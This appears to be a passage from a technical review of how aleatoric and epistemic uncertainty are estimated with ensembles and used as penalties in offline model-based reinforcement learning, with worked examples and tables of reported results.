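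However, the "aleatoric" estimate is actually an estimate of the total variance. The derivation assumes that the network's prediction p equals the average over all the candidates, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome under that average is also p(1 − p). The estimate would be 0.25 for both ensemble A and ensemble B, although the aleatoric variance of B is 0.0475. The error is small when the candidates nearly agree and grows as they disagree, which is when separating the two uncertainties matters most.

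Grünefeld and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could identify wrong answers from four language models. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a wrong answer a higher value than a right one. On a test of factual recall, the epistemic estimate scored 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.69. On questions about common misconceptions, a combination of both estimates did best, at 0.63. They explain that a model can be as confident in a wrong answer as in a right one. They also caution that the epistemic estimate has an unknown scale, so its ratio to the aleatoric estimate is meaningless. A designer could use the epistemic estimate to rank questions, but not to measure what share of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

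### A benchmark with known answers

The clearest evidence comes from data whose true uncertainties can be calculated. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) takes the inputs of 13 real datasets and generates new numerical outcomes from random functions with known noise. Because this process is known, the paper can calculate what an ideal learner should believe after seeing the training data. It compares 17 methods, given the same data, with that ideal on 312 tasks, repeating each task ten times.

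The true aleatoric variance and the ideal learner's epistemic variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation was between 0.33 and 0.57 for every pair of estimates tested except one, which came from a method based on decision trees and had a correlation of 1.00. Ordinary ensembles had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the 0.42 for the true aleatoric variance and the ideal learner. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, at least by this standard, excess correlation is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported. However, the earlier study used classifiers, and a regression network usually predicts its noise as a separate output, which avoids the squeezing of probabilities described above.

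The two estimates can have the right correlation with each other and still be inaccurate. Agreement with the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric ones. The methods with the least excess correlation were not generally the most accurate.

The benchmark also casts doubt on using unfamiliar inputs to test epistemic estimates. Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and checked whether their epistemic estimates were higher for red ones. Most methods did well, because red wines differ greatly from white ones overall. When the comparison used only red and white wines equally far from the training data, ensembles did best, and the two methods that had tracked the true epistemic uncertainty most closely did little better than chance. A method's score therefore depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the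 training data, and a good score doesn't show that the method measures epistemic uncertainty well.

These results tell us more about the estimators than about the concept. In the benchmark, the two quantities are correlated but well defined and clearly different, so a method that confuses them is wrong. They are well defined because the designers fixed the inputs, the noise and the prior over functions, which someone has to do according to the third view of the split.

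They also used two definitions of "epistemic" uncertainty. The first is the ideal learner's variance, and the second adds the squared distance between a method's prediction and the ideal one. The second therefore includes the error of a model that is too simple, like the straight line fitted to braking distances. The evidential network's two estimates were more correlated with each other than the true values were, by 0.15 under the first definition and 0.35 under the second. Every method followed the first quantity more closely than the second. An experiment can show that an estimator misses its target, but the designer has to choose the target, and there is reason to choose the second for a robot that must not overshoot.

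## Whether disagreement within an ensemble measures ignorance

Practitioners treat disagreement within an ensemble as a measure of ignorance because every member is trained to fit the same data, so the members have to agree where data are plentiful. Elsewhere, each member extrapolates in its own way. Suppose five networks learn a robot's braking distance from trials at speeds between 1 and 3. All five will predict about 4 metres at speed 2, but at speed 6 their predictions might range from 20 to 45 metres.

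Ensembling is simple, since it only requires running the same training program several times, and it has a good record. Kirsch (2024) criticizes ensembles in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* but acknowledges that they have done better than more complex approximations to a Bayesian posterior on many tasks, including detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### When the members are samples from a posterior

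For linear models with normally distributed noise and a normal prior, an ensemble can match the posterior exactly. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that each trained member is a true posterior sample if it fits its own copy of the data, with fresh noise added to every outcome, and if the penalty on its weights pulls them towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

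Suppose a robot measures a constant torque n times. The noise has a variance of 1, and the robot's prior for the torque is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each member then picks the estimate that minimizes

Σ (noisy copy of a measurement − estimate)² + (estimate − prior draw)².

The solution is the sum of the noisy copies and the prior draw, divided by n + 1. The n added noise terms and the prior draw each contribute a variance of 1 to that sum, so the variance among members is (n + 1)/(n + 1)², or 1/(n + 1). Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The table shows what happens if the designer leaves out one of the two ingredients:

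| Measurements | Posterior variance, and spread with both | Spread with fresh noise only | Spread with prior draws only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Nearly all the spread comes from the fresh noise when data are plentiful, and all of it comes from the prior draws when there are no data. The members of an ordinary ensemble have neither fresh noise nor prior draws. They train on identical data, and any penalty on large weights pulls them all towards zero, so in this example they would agree exactly after a single measurement.

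For neural networks, Osband and colleagues build each ensemble member from two networks, one with fixed random weights. Training adjusts only the other network, so that the sum of the two fits the data. Away from the data, the fixed networks still differ, which keeps the members' predictions different. They call the exact result for linear models a "sanity check" and do not claim that it carries over to neural networks.

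They tested these randomized prior functions on problems where an agent rarely sees a reward. In one, the agent must move right at every one of N steps to earn a reward of 1, and each move right carries a small penalty. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ attempts. Ensembles of 20 members with prior functions solved problems of up to 60 steps, with a learning time that grew roughly as N³. Ensembles without them failed on the large problems because, if every reward so far has been zero, their members can all learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. On a harder version of a pole-balancing task, only the agent with prior functions ever earned a positive total reward.

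He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, extend the idea to infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse than finite ones. Even with infinite width, an ordinary ensemble trained with squared error does not sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process. Adding a suitable random, untrainable function to each member makes the ensemble sample from that posterior and makes its predictions more cautious.

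### A spread set by the starting weights

The spread in an ordinary ensemble must come from the training procedure, mainly from the random starting weights. Young works out the consequences for a linear model with more weights than training examples. Suppose the model predicts the torque of a robot's motor as w₁ × speed + w₂ × load, and the robot carried no load in any training example. Training determines w₁ but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the training error. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, the variance among the members' predictions at a load of 3 is 9α².

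The correct variance depends on the prior. If a reasonable prior for w₂ has a standard deviation of τ, the posterior variance at that load is 9τ², so the ensemble's estimate is (α/τ)² times the correct value. With τ at 1, starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 give 1% of the correct variance, and starting weights with a standard deviation of 10 give 100 times the correct variance. In Young's simulations, with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 followed the formula closely over a wide range of α, and were right only where α equaled τ.

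The factor is the same at every input, so in this model disagreement ranks inputs correctly even when its size is wrong. That is enough to choose which input to label next. But designers choose α to make training run well, and have no reason to match it to anyone's beliefs about motors. A penalty on large weights would also shrink w₂ to zero in every member and remove the disagreement.

The ranking is no longer correct in more realistic models. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, analyse networks whose hidden units have fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the output layer. They prove that if such networks have more hidden units than training examples, the average of infinitely many of them equals a single, infinitely wide network. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared difference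 between one member and the infinitely wide network, so it measures how much a prediction would change if the network were larger.

If the hidden units' outputs are normally distributed, which is a strong assumption, this variance is proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. The scale still depends on the network, because the formula divides by D − N − 1, where D is the number of hidden units and N is the number of examples. With 6 examples, going from 200 units to 2,000 cuts the disagreement about tenfold, although the posterior variance stays the same. Without the assumption, the proportionality fails. Dern and colleagues plotted the two variances for a common type of hidden unit and found that they changed in substantially different ways from one input to another.

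*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) had earlier reported experiments that also cast doubt on whether disagreement measures ignorance. If it does, disagreement should be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones for which a single network is equally uncertain. The experiments did not show this, and the paper recommends caution in using ensembles to distinguish sources of uncertainty.

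Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer the best defence of ordinary ensembles. They prove that if many models are trained on randomly reweighted versions of the data, a method called the bootstrap, the mutual information among the models approaches the Bayesian value as the data grow. They then divide this mutual information into a part due to the reweighting and a part due to random seeds, which set each model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. An ordinary ensemble captures only the part due to seeds, but that part was the larger one on the classification tasks they tried. They take this to explain why ensembles work.

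The proof assumes that the model can represent the truth and that the data determine one best set of parameters. If training finds that set, it will find it from any starting point, so the seeds will contribute nothing. In the experiments, the seeds contribute most of the total. The networks therefore do not meet the proof's conditions, and the proof does not establish that their disagreement has the right size.

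### When every member has already averaged

Young's other theorem is about a different kind of training, in which a network learns to make forecasts from each of many separate datasets. For example, the datasets could be records from millions of buildings, each with a north and a south corridor. Half the buildings have a beam in the south corridor, which raises the chance of a violation there from 10% to 90%. For each building, the network receives the results of 12 trips north, which give no information about the beam, and forecasts the result of the first trip south.

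With logarithmic loss the best forecast is 50%, so every member that trains successfully converges to it. In Young's experiment, the mutual information within ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. The mutual information between the beam and the outcome was 0.368 nats throughout (the same 0.53 bits as before). If the members had been posterior samples, half would have forecast 10% and half 90%, and their disagreement would have been the correct 0.368 nats.

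Young concludes that successful training destroys the signal that disagreement should carry. This is true of networks trained across many datasets, which for Young include models that learn from examples in their input. But each of these networks has already averaged over the two possibilities, so every forecast includes the uncertainty about the beam. The members could only disagree about how common beams are, and after training on millions of buildings they agree on that. The theorem does not cover the usual ensemble, whose members all train on one dataset. For a robot that has made trips in only one building, the starting weights would determine how the members' forecasts for the south corridor differ, as they did for the unfamiliar load.

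Kirsch produces the same effect with ordinary networks by building ensembles of ensembles. If each group averages M independently trained members, the variance among the group averages is the variance among members divided by M. For ensemble B, whose members predicted 0.05 or 0.95, the variance is 0.2025 among single members but 0.017 among groups of 12. The forecast is still 0.5 and nobody has learned anything about the corridor. The disagreement has moved inside the groups, as an exact identity shows:

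disagreement among all members = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups.

Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of up to 12. As the groups grew, they disagreed less, and their disagreement became somewhat worse at picking out images from an unfamiliar collection. Nobody needs to measure disagreement between groups when the individual classifiers are available, but the experiment matters because Kirsch suspects that a single large network averages over many internal parts that disagree. If so, an ensemble of large networks would be an ensemble of ensembles.

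### More data and larger networks

Such internal averaging would explain a pattern that *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reported in Bayesian networks, whose epistemic estimates were lower than expected where uncertainty should have been high. Fellaji and colleagues turned the expectations into two tests. Disagreement should fall as the training set grows, and it should rise with the size of the network, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. For a linear model with k independent terms, they derive an average epistemic variance of

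k / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²),

where σ₀² is the prior variance of each coefficient, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. It falls with n and rises with k. They have no such formula for neural networks, where the second expectation depends more on the choice of prior.

They trained ensembles of ten networks on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The training sets ranged from 0.5% of the available images to all of them, and the largest networks had 16 times as many units in each hidden layer as the smallest. The table shows how often a step up in training set or network size changed disagreement in the expected direction. The "conflictual" columns show the results for their proposed remedy.

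| Collection | Fell with more data: ordinary | Fell with more data: conflictual | Rose with network size: ordinary | Rose with network size: conflictual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| SVHN | 88% | 97% | 17% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 98% | 15% | 100% |

On the photographs, ordinary ensembles disagreed more after most increases in the amount of data. Under an exact posterior, mutual information can't rise on average as data is added, so Fellaji and colleagues attribute the rise to the ensemble's poor approximation of the posterior, not to the formula. On all three collections, larger networks usually disagreed less.

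Their remedy biases each of the ten networks toward a different class. For every 20 real examples, the training loss includes the equivalent of one false example labelled with that class. The networks disagree when data is scarce, and the real examples gradually outweigh the false ones as data is added. Average accuracy across all the sizes tested was slightly higher than for ordinary ensembles. The chance of ranking an unfamiliar image above a familiar one rose from 0.69 to 0.74 for networks trained on photographs but fell from 0.88 to 0.86 for those trained on digits. Disagreement also predicted the networks' mistakes on house numbers less well, with a score of 0.78 compared with 0.83.

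The remedy has a flaw that these tests do not reveal. The number of false examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, so their influence does not fade as data accumulates. With unlimited data, if an image certainly belongs to one class, the network that favours that class gives it a probability of 1. Each of the other nine gives it 1/1.05, or 0.952, and assigns the remaining 0.048 to the class it favours. The mutual information is then 0.14 bits, although there is nothing left to learn. Keeping the number of false examples fixed would remove the flaw here. The penalty in evidential networks has the same flaw.

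Kirsch found the same effect of network size on the handwritten digits. As the networks in an ensemble of ten grew wider, their disagreement fell while their accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on. Even so, it separated clothing from digits slightly better as the networks grew wider.

To test the idea of internal averaging, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one very wide network by training masks that switch off different sets of its weights. The ten disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. But the masks were trained partly to differ from one another, so some of this disagreement may come from that training. Kirsch also split large image classifiers into parts by removing a step that averages over regions of the image. For several classifiers, disagreement among the parts was a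 better guide to accuracy than the entropy of the original network. But calibration was worse, and adjusting the original network's confidence removed much of the advantage. Kirsch calls the results mixed and accepts that they do not prove the explanation.

Kirsch's suggested link to the theory of infinitely wide networks is weaker still, as Kirsch recognizes. On this account, infinitely wide networks would not disagree because they all learn the same function whatever their starting weights, but this is true only if their outputs before training are negligible. Otherwise, each network keeps part of its random starting function wherever there are no data, just as the torque model kept the starting value of w₂.

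### Agreement built into the network

Members can also agree because the network's design limits how much they can differ. A graph neural network makes predictions about connected items, such as junctions in a road network, based partly on each item's neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets. Compared with a single network, the ensembles raised the typical probability assigned to the correct answer by less than 1% in classification and by about 5% in most regression tasks. Earlier studies of image models found gains of around 20%.

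Most of the small gain in regression came from averaging the predictions. Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the learned variance of one randomly chosen member, leaving out the disagreement, and this did nearly as well as the full ensemble on two of the three datasets they analysed this way. Epistemic uncertainty was a small part of the total on every dataset. That would not be a fault if the networks had little left to learn, but the gain from using an ensemble was no larger on data unlike the training set, where errors were larger.

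Ensembles failed most clearly at estimating traffic speeds in places with no sensor. The ensemble's average negative log-probability for the true speeds was 2.39 (lower is better), compared with 1.37 for predicting the same average and spread everywhere and 0.98 for a Gaussian process designed for road networks. The Gaussian process was less certain far from the sensors, while the ensemble was confident nearly everywhere. The ensemble's disagreement was only part of the problem. A single network scored 2.51 because its learned variance was already too small, and the ensemble did not correct this.

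Vieira and colleagues explain the agreement with a bound. They measure how smooth a set of predictions is by adding up the squared differences between neighbours. Suppose three junctions lie in a row, with sensors at the outer two showing 50 and 60 km/h. If the prediction for the middle junction is z, the sum is

(z − 50)² + (60 − z)² = 50 + 2(z − 55)².

The sum can't be less than 50 if the predictions match the sensors. If the network's design keeps the sum at or below 58 on average, the average of (z − 55)² is at most 4, so the standard deviation among members is at most 2 km/h. The general bound works the same way, limiting disagreement by how much roughness the design allows beyond what fitting the data requires. More layers usually make the predictions smoother, which leaves less room for disagreement.

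The bound does not depend on whether real traffic is smooth. If a crash had slowed the middle junction to 20 km/h, the members would still agree on about 55. The bound is also not a full explanation, as Vieira and colleagues point out, because a Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32 on the traffic task. That version samples weights around one solution instead of comparing separately trained solutions, and apparently comes closer to the limit set by the bound.

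### Errors that all members share

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every member makes. Straight-line models of braking distance, for example, would all settle on the same wrong line. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, estimate how large such shared errors are for language models, which predict the next piece of a text. They divide a typical member's avoidable loss into two parts:

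average member's loss − unavoidable loss = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − unavoidable loss).

The first bracket, which they call the visible part, is how much averaging the predictions reduces the loss. It is zero if the members agree. The second bracket, the invisible part, includes every error the members share. For ensemble A, whose members all predicted 0.5 when the true probability of a violation was 0.9, the average loss is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are unavoidable. The other 0.53 bits are avoidable, and they are all in the invisible part because the members agree.

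Across several families of language models, the part of the models' ignorance visible as disagreement fell by 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in model size, and the invisible part fell by 32% to 53%. The invisible part fell faster within each family, so disagreement among larger models reflected a larger share of what they had failed to learn. This means larger models can disagree less without becoming more overconfident, which is a useful corrective to the studies of image classifiers. However, the size of the invisible part is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how predictable text would be for a perfect model. Extra training data made little difference to the visible part, at least in small models already trained on a moderate amount.

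Disagreement also depended on how the ensemble was made. One way to save computation is to train a single model part of the way, then continue training several copies on the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later the copies separate, the less they disagree. They expect the same problem in ensembles that add small sets of trainable weights to one finished model. The best possible prediction of the text is the same in each case, so a designer who saves computation this way also lowers the reported ignorance.

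Disagreement is still informative. Two networks that give different probabilities for the same event, from the same inputs, can't both be right, so training has left a question unresolved that more evidence or a better model could settle. Agreement is much weaker evidence of knowledge. If five networks all give a 50% chance of a violation on the first trip south, the outcome may really be random, or there may be a beam that none of their data covers.

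## What the uncertainty penalties in reinforcement learning compute

Some uncertainty penalties use only ensemble disagreement, at least one uses only the learned variance, and others combine the two. Yet designers often describe an uncertainty penalty as a penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

### Planning in a model with errors

Many of these penalties come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't test actions in the environment. In the model-based version, the agent first trains a model to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. It then uses the model to simulate experience and adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.

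This search tends to find the model's errors. Suppose 100 plans are each worth exactly 10, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average, and the agent will choose that plan because of its error. Researchers call this model exploitation. It is worse offline because the errors are usually larger far from the recorded data and the agent can't collect new data to correct them.

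Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, work out exactly how much the errors matter. Call the reward that a policy would really earn from a state onwards the value of that state. For a given state and action, let G be the expected value of the next state according to the model, minus its expected value in reality. Then

predicted return − true return = γ × (discounted sum of G over the steps the policy takes in the model).

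For example, suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for its first step and then reaches either its dock, worth 10, or a dead end, worth 0. The probability of reaching the dock is 0.9 under the model but 0.6 in reality, so the expected value of the next state is 9 under the model and 6 in reality, and G is 9 − 6 = 3. With γ = 0.9, the predicted return is 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 and the true return is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The difference is 2.7, which equals γG = 0.9 × 3.

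If the agent subtracts at least γ|G| from the reward at each step, a policy's penalized return in the model can't exceed its true return. Yu and colleagues also prove that the true return of the policy with the highest penalized return falls short of any other policy's by at most twice that other policy's total penalty. It therefore does nearly as well in reality as any policy that stays where the penalty is small.

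Chance alone does not contribute to G. If the model had given the dock its true probability of 0.6, G would be zero, although the robot still could not tell where it would end up. G can also be large when every member of an ensemble agrees, because it measures the difference between the model and the world, not disagreement among the members. The proof therefore supports a penalty on the model's actual error.

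Nobody can compute that error without knowing the real dynamics. In their proof, Yu and colleagues assume that an upper bound on it is available. Their working algorithm uses a statistic of an ensemble in place of that bound, which they say "lacks theoretical guarantees".

### Three substitutes for the unknown error

Suppose each of N ensemble members predicts a normal distribution for the next state, with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. For a state described by a single number, three common penalties are:

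- largest learned deviation = the largest σᵢ
- largest pairwise difference = the largest |μᵢ − μⱼ|
- full ensemble deviation = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄²]

Yu and colleagues' MOPO uses as its penalty the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts. They call it a standard deviation but write it with the symbol for a covariance matrix. Kidambi and co-authors' MOReL uses the largest difference between any two models' predictions. The full ensemble deviation is the square root of the total variance, so it contains both parts of the variance split. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this measure was surprisingly little used in the field, although it was standard elsewhere.

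In this example, an ensemble of two members makes predictions in two states. In state X, both members predict a mean of 1 with a deviation of 2. In state Y, they predict means of −2 and 2, each with a deviation of 0.1. The last column of the table gives the true gap between model and world if one of the two members is exactly right. The gap is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn the ensemble's combined prediction into the true distribution, which is one of the distances Yu and colleagues use to bound G.

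| State | Largest learned deviation | Largest pairwise difference | Full ensemble deviation | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: members agree on a noisy outcome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Y: members disagree, each predicting little noise | 0.1 | 4 | about 2 | 2 |

The learned deviation is 20 times as large for X as for Y, and the full deviation is nearly the same for both states. The pairwise difference is zero for X, and it is the only one of the three measures that clearly ranks the two states correctly.

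That conclusion depends on the noise in X being real. Suppose instead that the world is deterministic and the members predict noise only because they fit the data badly, as the straight-line model did for braking distances. The true gap in X is then at least 1.6, and the learned deviation of 2 is much closer to it than the pairwise difference of 0. A designer therefore can't tell which penalty is better without knowing whether the world is random at that point, and neither penalty provides that information.

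Lu and colleagues also examined two penalties that measure disagreement relative to the predicted noise. The first is the variance of the log-probabilities that all the members assign to a next state drawn from one of them. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one member's prediction and the combined prediction of the rest. Both penalties are zero in X, but in Y they are about 160,000 and 800. If the members in Y predicted a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, with the same means, the penalties would fall to about 10,000 and 200. This sensitivity to small changes in the learned variance makes them hard to weigh against a reward.

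In practice, a state consists of many numbers, such as the angle and speed of every joint, and these formulas combine the deviations or differences for all of them. G depends only on the numbers that affect future reward. If two models disagree only about a joint angle that doesn't affect future reward, G is zero but the pairwise difference is not.

### Comparison with actual model errors

Lu and colleagues tested the penalties against real errors on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In the transfer test, they trained ensembles on data recorded under one policy and measured their errors on data recorded under other policies. In the exploitation test, they trained policies in the model with no penalty and kept those whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They then replayed each imagined step of these policies in the simulator to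 get the true next state. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error of the predicted next state.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Full ensemble deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
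| Variance of log-probabilities | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence from other members | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Newer agents have overtaken the ones in this comparison, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it still helps in understanding the formulas. The first three penalties performed almost equally well, even though they had very different values for X and Y. On HalfCheetah, all three tracked the errors less closely in the regions that an exploiting policy tends to reach, which is where a penalty has to work. There was no such drop on Hopper.

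The similar scores are less surprising given that the simulator is deterministic. The same state and action always lead to the same next state, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero everywhere and the learned variance can't reflect randomness in the simulator. The usual training loss pushes the learned variance towards the typical squared error, whatever causes the error. Here all of the error comes from the model, so a learned variance that predicts the size of that error is a reasonable penalty.

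The correlation of 0.78 does not show that the same penalty would work in a noisy environment, where the learned variance would be high even in a gusty corridor that the model had learned perfectly. According to Lu and colleagues, research on offline model-based agents had so far considered only deterministic environments. Tests in such environments can't show whether a penalty steers the agent away from what the model hasn't learned or from randomness.

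The penalties also do not reliably measure distance from the training data. Lu and colleagues tested how well each penalty identified the 10% of steps with the largest errors and, separately, the 10% farthest from any recorded state and action. The score was the probability that a step in the relevant 10% received a higher penalty than a step outside it. The first three penalties scored 0.89 or 0.90 for errors and between 0.76 and 0.79 for distance. Some imagined steps were accurate despite being far from the data, and Lu and colleagues suggest that being free to use them may explain part of the success of model-based agents.

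### The size of the penalty

The size of the penalty matters because the agent subtracts it from a reward, whereas a rank correlation ignores scale. That size depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with uncertainty, such as the number of ensemble members. If the members' means are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest pairwise difference averages 2.3 for five members, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for a hundred. Going from five members to a hundred would therefore more than double the penalty and make the agent more cautious. Lu and colleagues found that the full ensemble deviation changed much less with the number of members.

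Squaring a penalty can also change which plan gets the larger total penalty, even though it ranks individual steps in the same order. Suppose one plan has two steps with standard deviations of 0 and 5, and another has two steps with standard deviations of 3 each. The first plan has the smaller total deviation (5 against 6) but the larger total variance (25 against 18), so it looks safer only if the penalty isn't squared. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, the variance never worked well as a penalty on Hopper but brought large gains on HalfCheetah.

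A designer can compensate for some of these differences by adjusting the coefficient λ that multiplies the penalty. Lu and colleagues used a search algorithm to select the penalty, λ, the ensemble size and the length of the imagined trips for each of 12 datasets. The selected values of λ ranged from 0.21 to 39. The selected penalty was the full deviation for six datasets, its square for three, and the largest learned deviation for the other three. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the tuned agents averaged 65.2, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with its original settings. When so many settings can be tuned, good performance is weak evidence that the penalty accurately estimates anything.

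Yu and colleagues had already published results that support the same conclusion. They trained a HalfCheetah agent on data from ordinary running but rewarded it for jumping, which took it well outside its data. The average return was 4,017 with the learned deviation as the penalty, 3,577 with ensemble disagreement and −981 with no penalty. Using the model's true prediction error as the penalty gave 3,819, slightly less than the learned deviation. On a more familiar running task, the average return was 6,406 with the learned deviation and 6,409 with no penalty. A penalty can prevent very low returns, but the return is a poor test of how well the penalty measures error.

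### One penalty with three interpretations

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that earlier papers had interpreted the same kind of uncertainty penalty as aleatoric, as epistemic and as both. They cite MOPO for the aleatoric interpretation, although Yu and colleagues, who developed MOPO, wrote that they wanted to capture both kinds of uncertainty.

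The confusion has a mathematical source, because a quite different argument leads to a penalty of the same form. Ni and colleagues consider an adversary who can change the real dynamics to the agent's disadvantage but pays a price of α for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If V is the value of the next state, the agent can then count on

−α ln E[exp(−V/α)] ≈ E[V] − Var(V)/(2α),

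where the average and the variance are over the chance in the real dynamics. If V is 4 or 6 with equal probability and α is 5, the approximation gives 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, and the exact figure is 4.901.

This penalty is purely aleatoric, since the variance would be the same for someone who knew the dynamics perfectly. The penalty that Yu and colleagues derive would be zero if the dynamics were known perfectly. Both arguments lead to subtracting a multiple of "uncertainty" from the agent's reward. Ni and colleagues explain that practical methods estimate the variance with an ensemble, so by the law of total variance the estimate also includes disagreement among the ensemble's members. The penalty in practice therefore mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, whichever argument the designer started from.

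The paper's own agent, NEUBAY, uses no penalty. It trains on rollouts simulated by an ensemble of 100 models, treats the ensemble as a posterior and maximizes the average return. Its policy has a memory, so it can infer during a rollout which model fits best. NEUBAY uses ensemble disagreement only to cut rollouts short where the models may be unreliable. A rollout ends when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

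Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of a penalty with two slot machines. The recorded data cover only the first, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's disagreement is about ten times as large for the second, so an agent with a large enough λ always plays the first, even if the second pays out far more often. NEUBAY tries the second machine briefly and then keeps playing whichever turns out better, losing a little reward in the trial if the second is worse.

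They then put a penalty back into NEUBAY, equal to λ times the standard deviation of the members' mean predictions, divided by its average over the dataset. The table shows the average scores:

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 tasks | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 tasks | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
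| Adroit robotic hand, 3 tasks | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze navigation, 4 tasks | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, the penalty improved scores little or not at all, and a strong penalty lowered them. However, Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the agent without a penalty, which favors that agent in the comparison. The penalty's effect also varied widely between tasks, as did the best λ. On one Hopper dataset, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues recommend restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

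A penalty may also help for reasons unrelated to errors in the model. Agents usually stop a simulated trajectory early and use an estimate of the last state's value in place of the remaining rewards. Sims and co-authors, cited by Ni and colleagues, found that training may never correct these estimates for states that the agent reaches only at the end of its simulated trajectories. The agent can then greatly overestimate the value of those states, even if its model is perfect. A penalty on uncertain steps can hide this problem, but the penalty shrinks as the model improves, and the overestimation reappears.

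NEUBAY's results fit this account. Ni and colleagues tried ending imagined rollouts sooner, once the ensemble's disagreement passed the 90th percentile of its values on the recorded steps. The average score on the D4RL locomotion tasks dropped from 80.1 to 22.5. The agent's value estimates became much too high, even though it was relying on the ensemble only where its members agreed most closely. So when a penalty on disagreement improves performance, that doesn't show that the disagreement measured the error that was hurting performance.

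### Disagreement about value

Some agents without a world model train an ensemble of critics, networks that each estimate the total future reward of an action, and penalize disagreement among them. This penalty is more relevant to the task than one based on disagreement among world models, because differences that don't affect reward don't contribute to it. But critics learn from noisy returns, so with limited data their estimates vary with the noise as well as with the agent's ignorance.

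Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, studied such an agent on a problem with plenty of real chance. It decides how long to hold buses at stops on a simulated line with 22 stops, so that they don't bunch together. Passengers arrive at random and traffic speeds vary. The original design had ten critics and separate terms for the two kinds of uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues report the following rewards over the last 100 days of training, averaged over three runs, where a smaller loss is better:

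| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ten critics, both terms | −435,000 |
| Ordinary agent with two critics | −504,000 |
| "Aleatoric-Only" | −519,000 |
| "Epistemic-Only" | −926,000 |

In separate evaluation runs, the "Epistemic-Only" agent scored −863,000, about as bad as never holding a bus (−841,000 in a single run). This might suggest that a penalty on epistemic uncertainty fails in a noisy world unless something else handles the noise.

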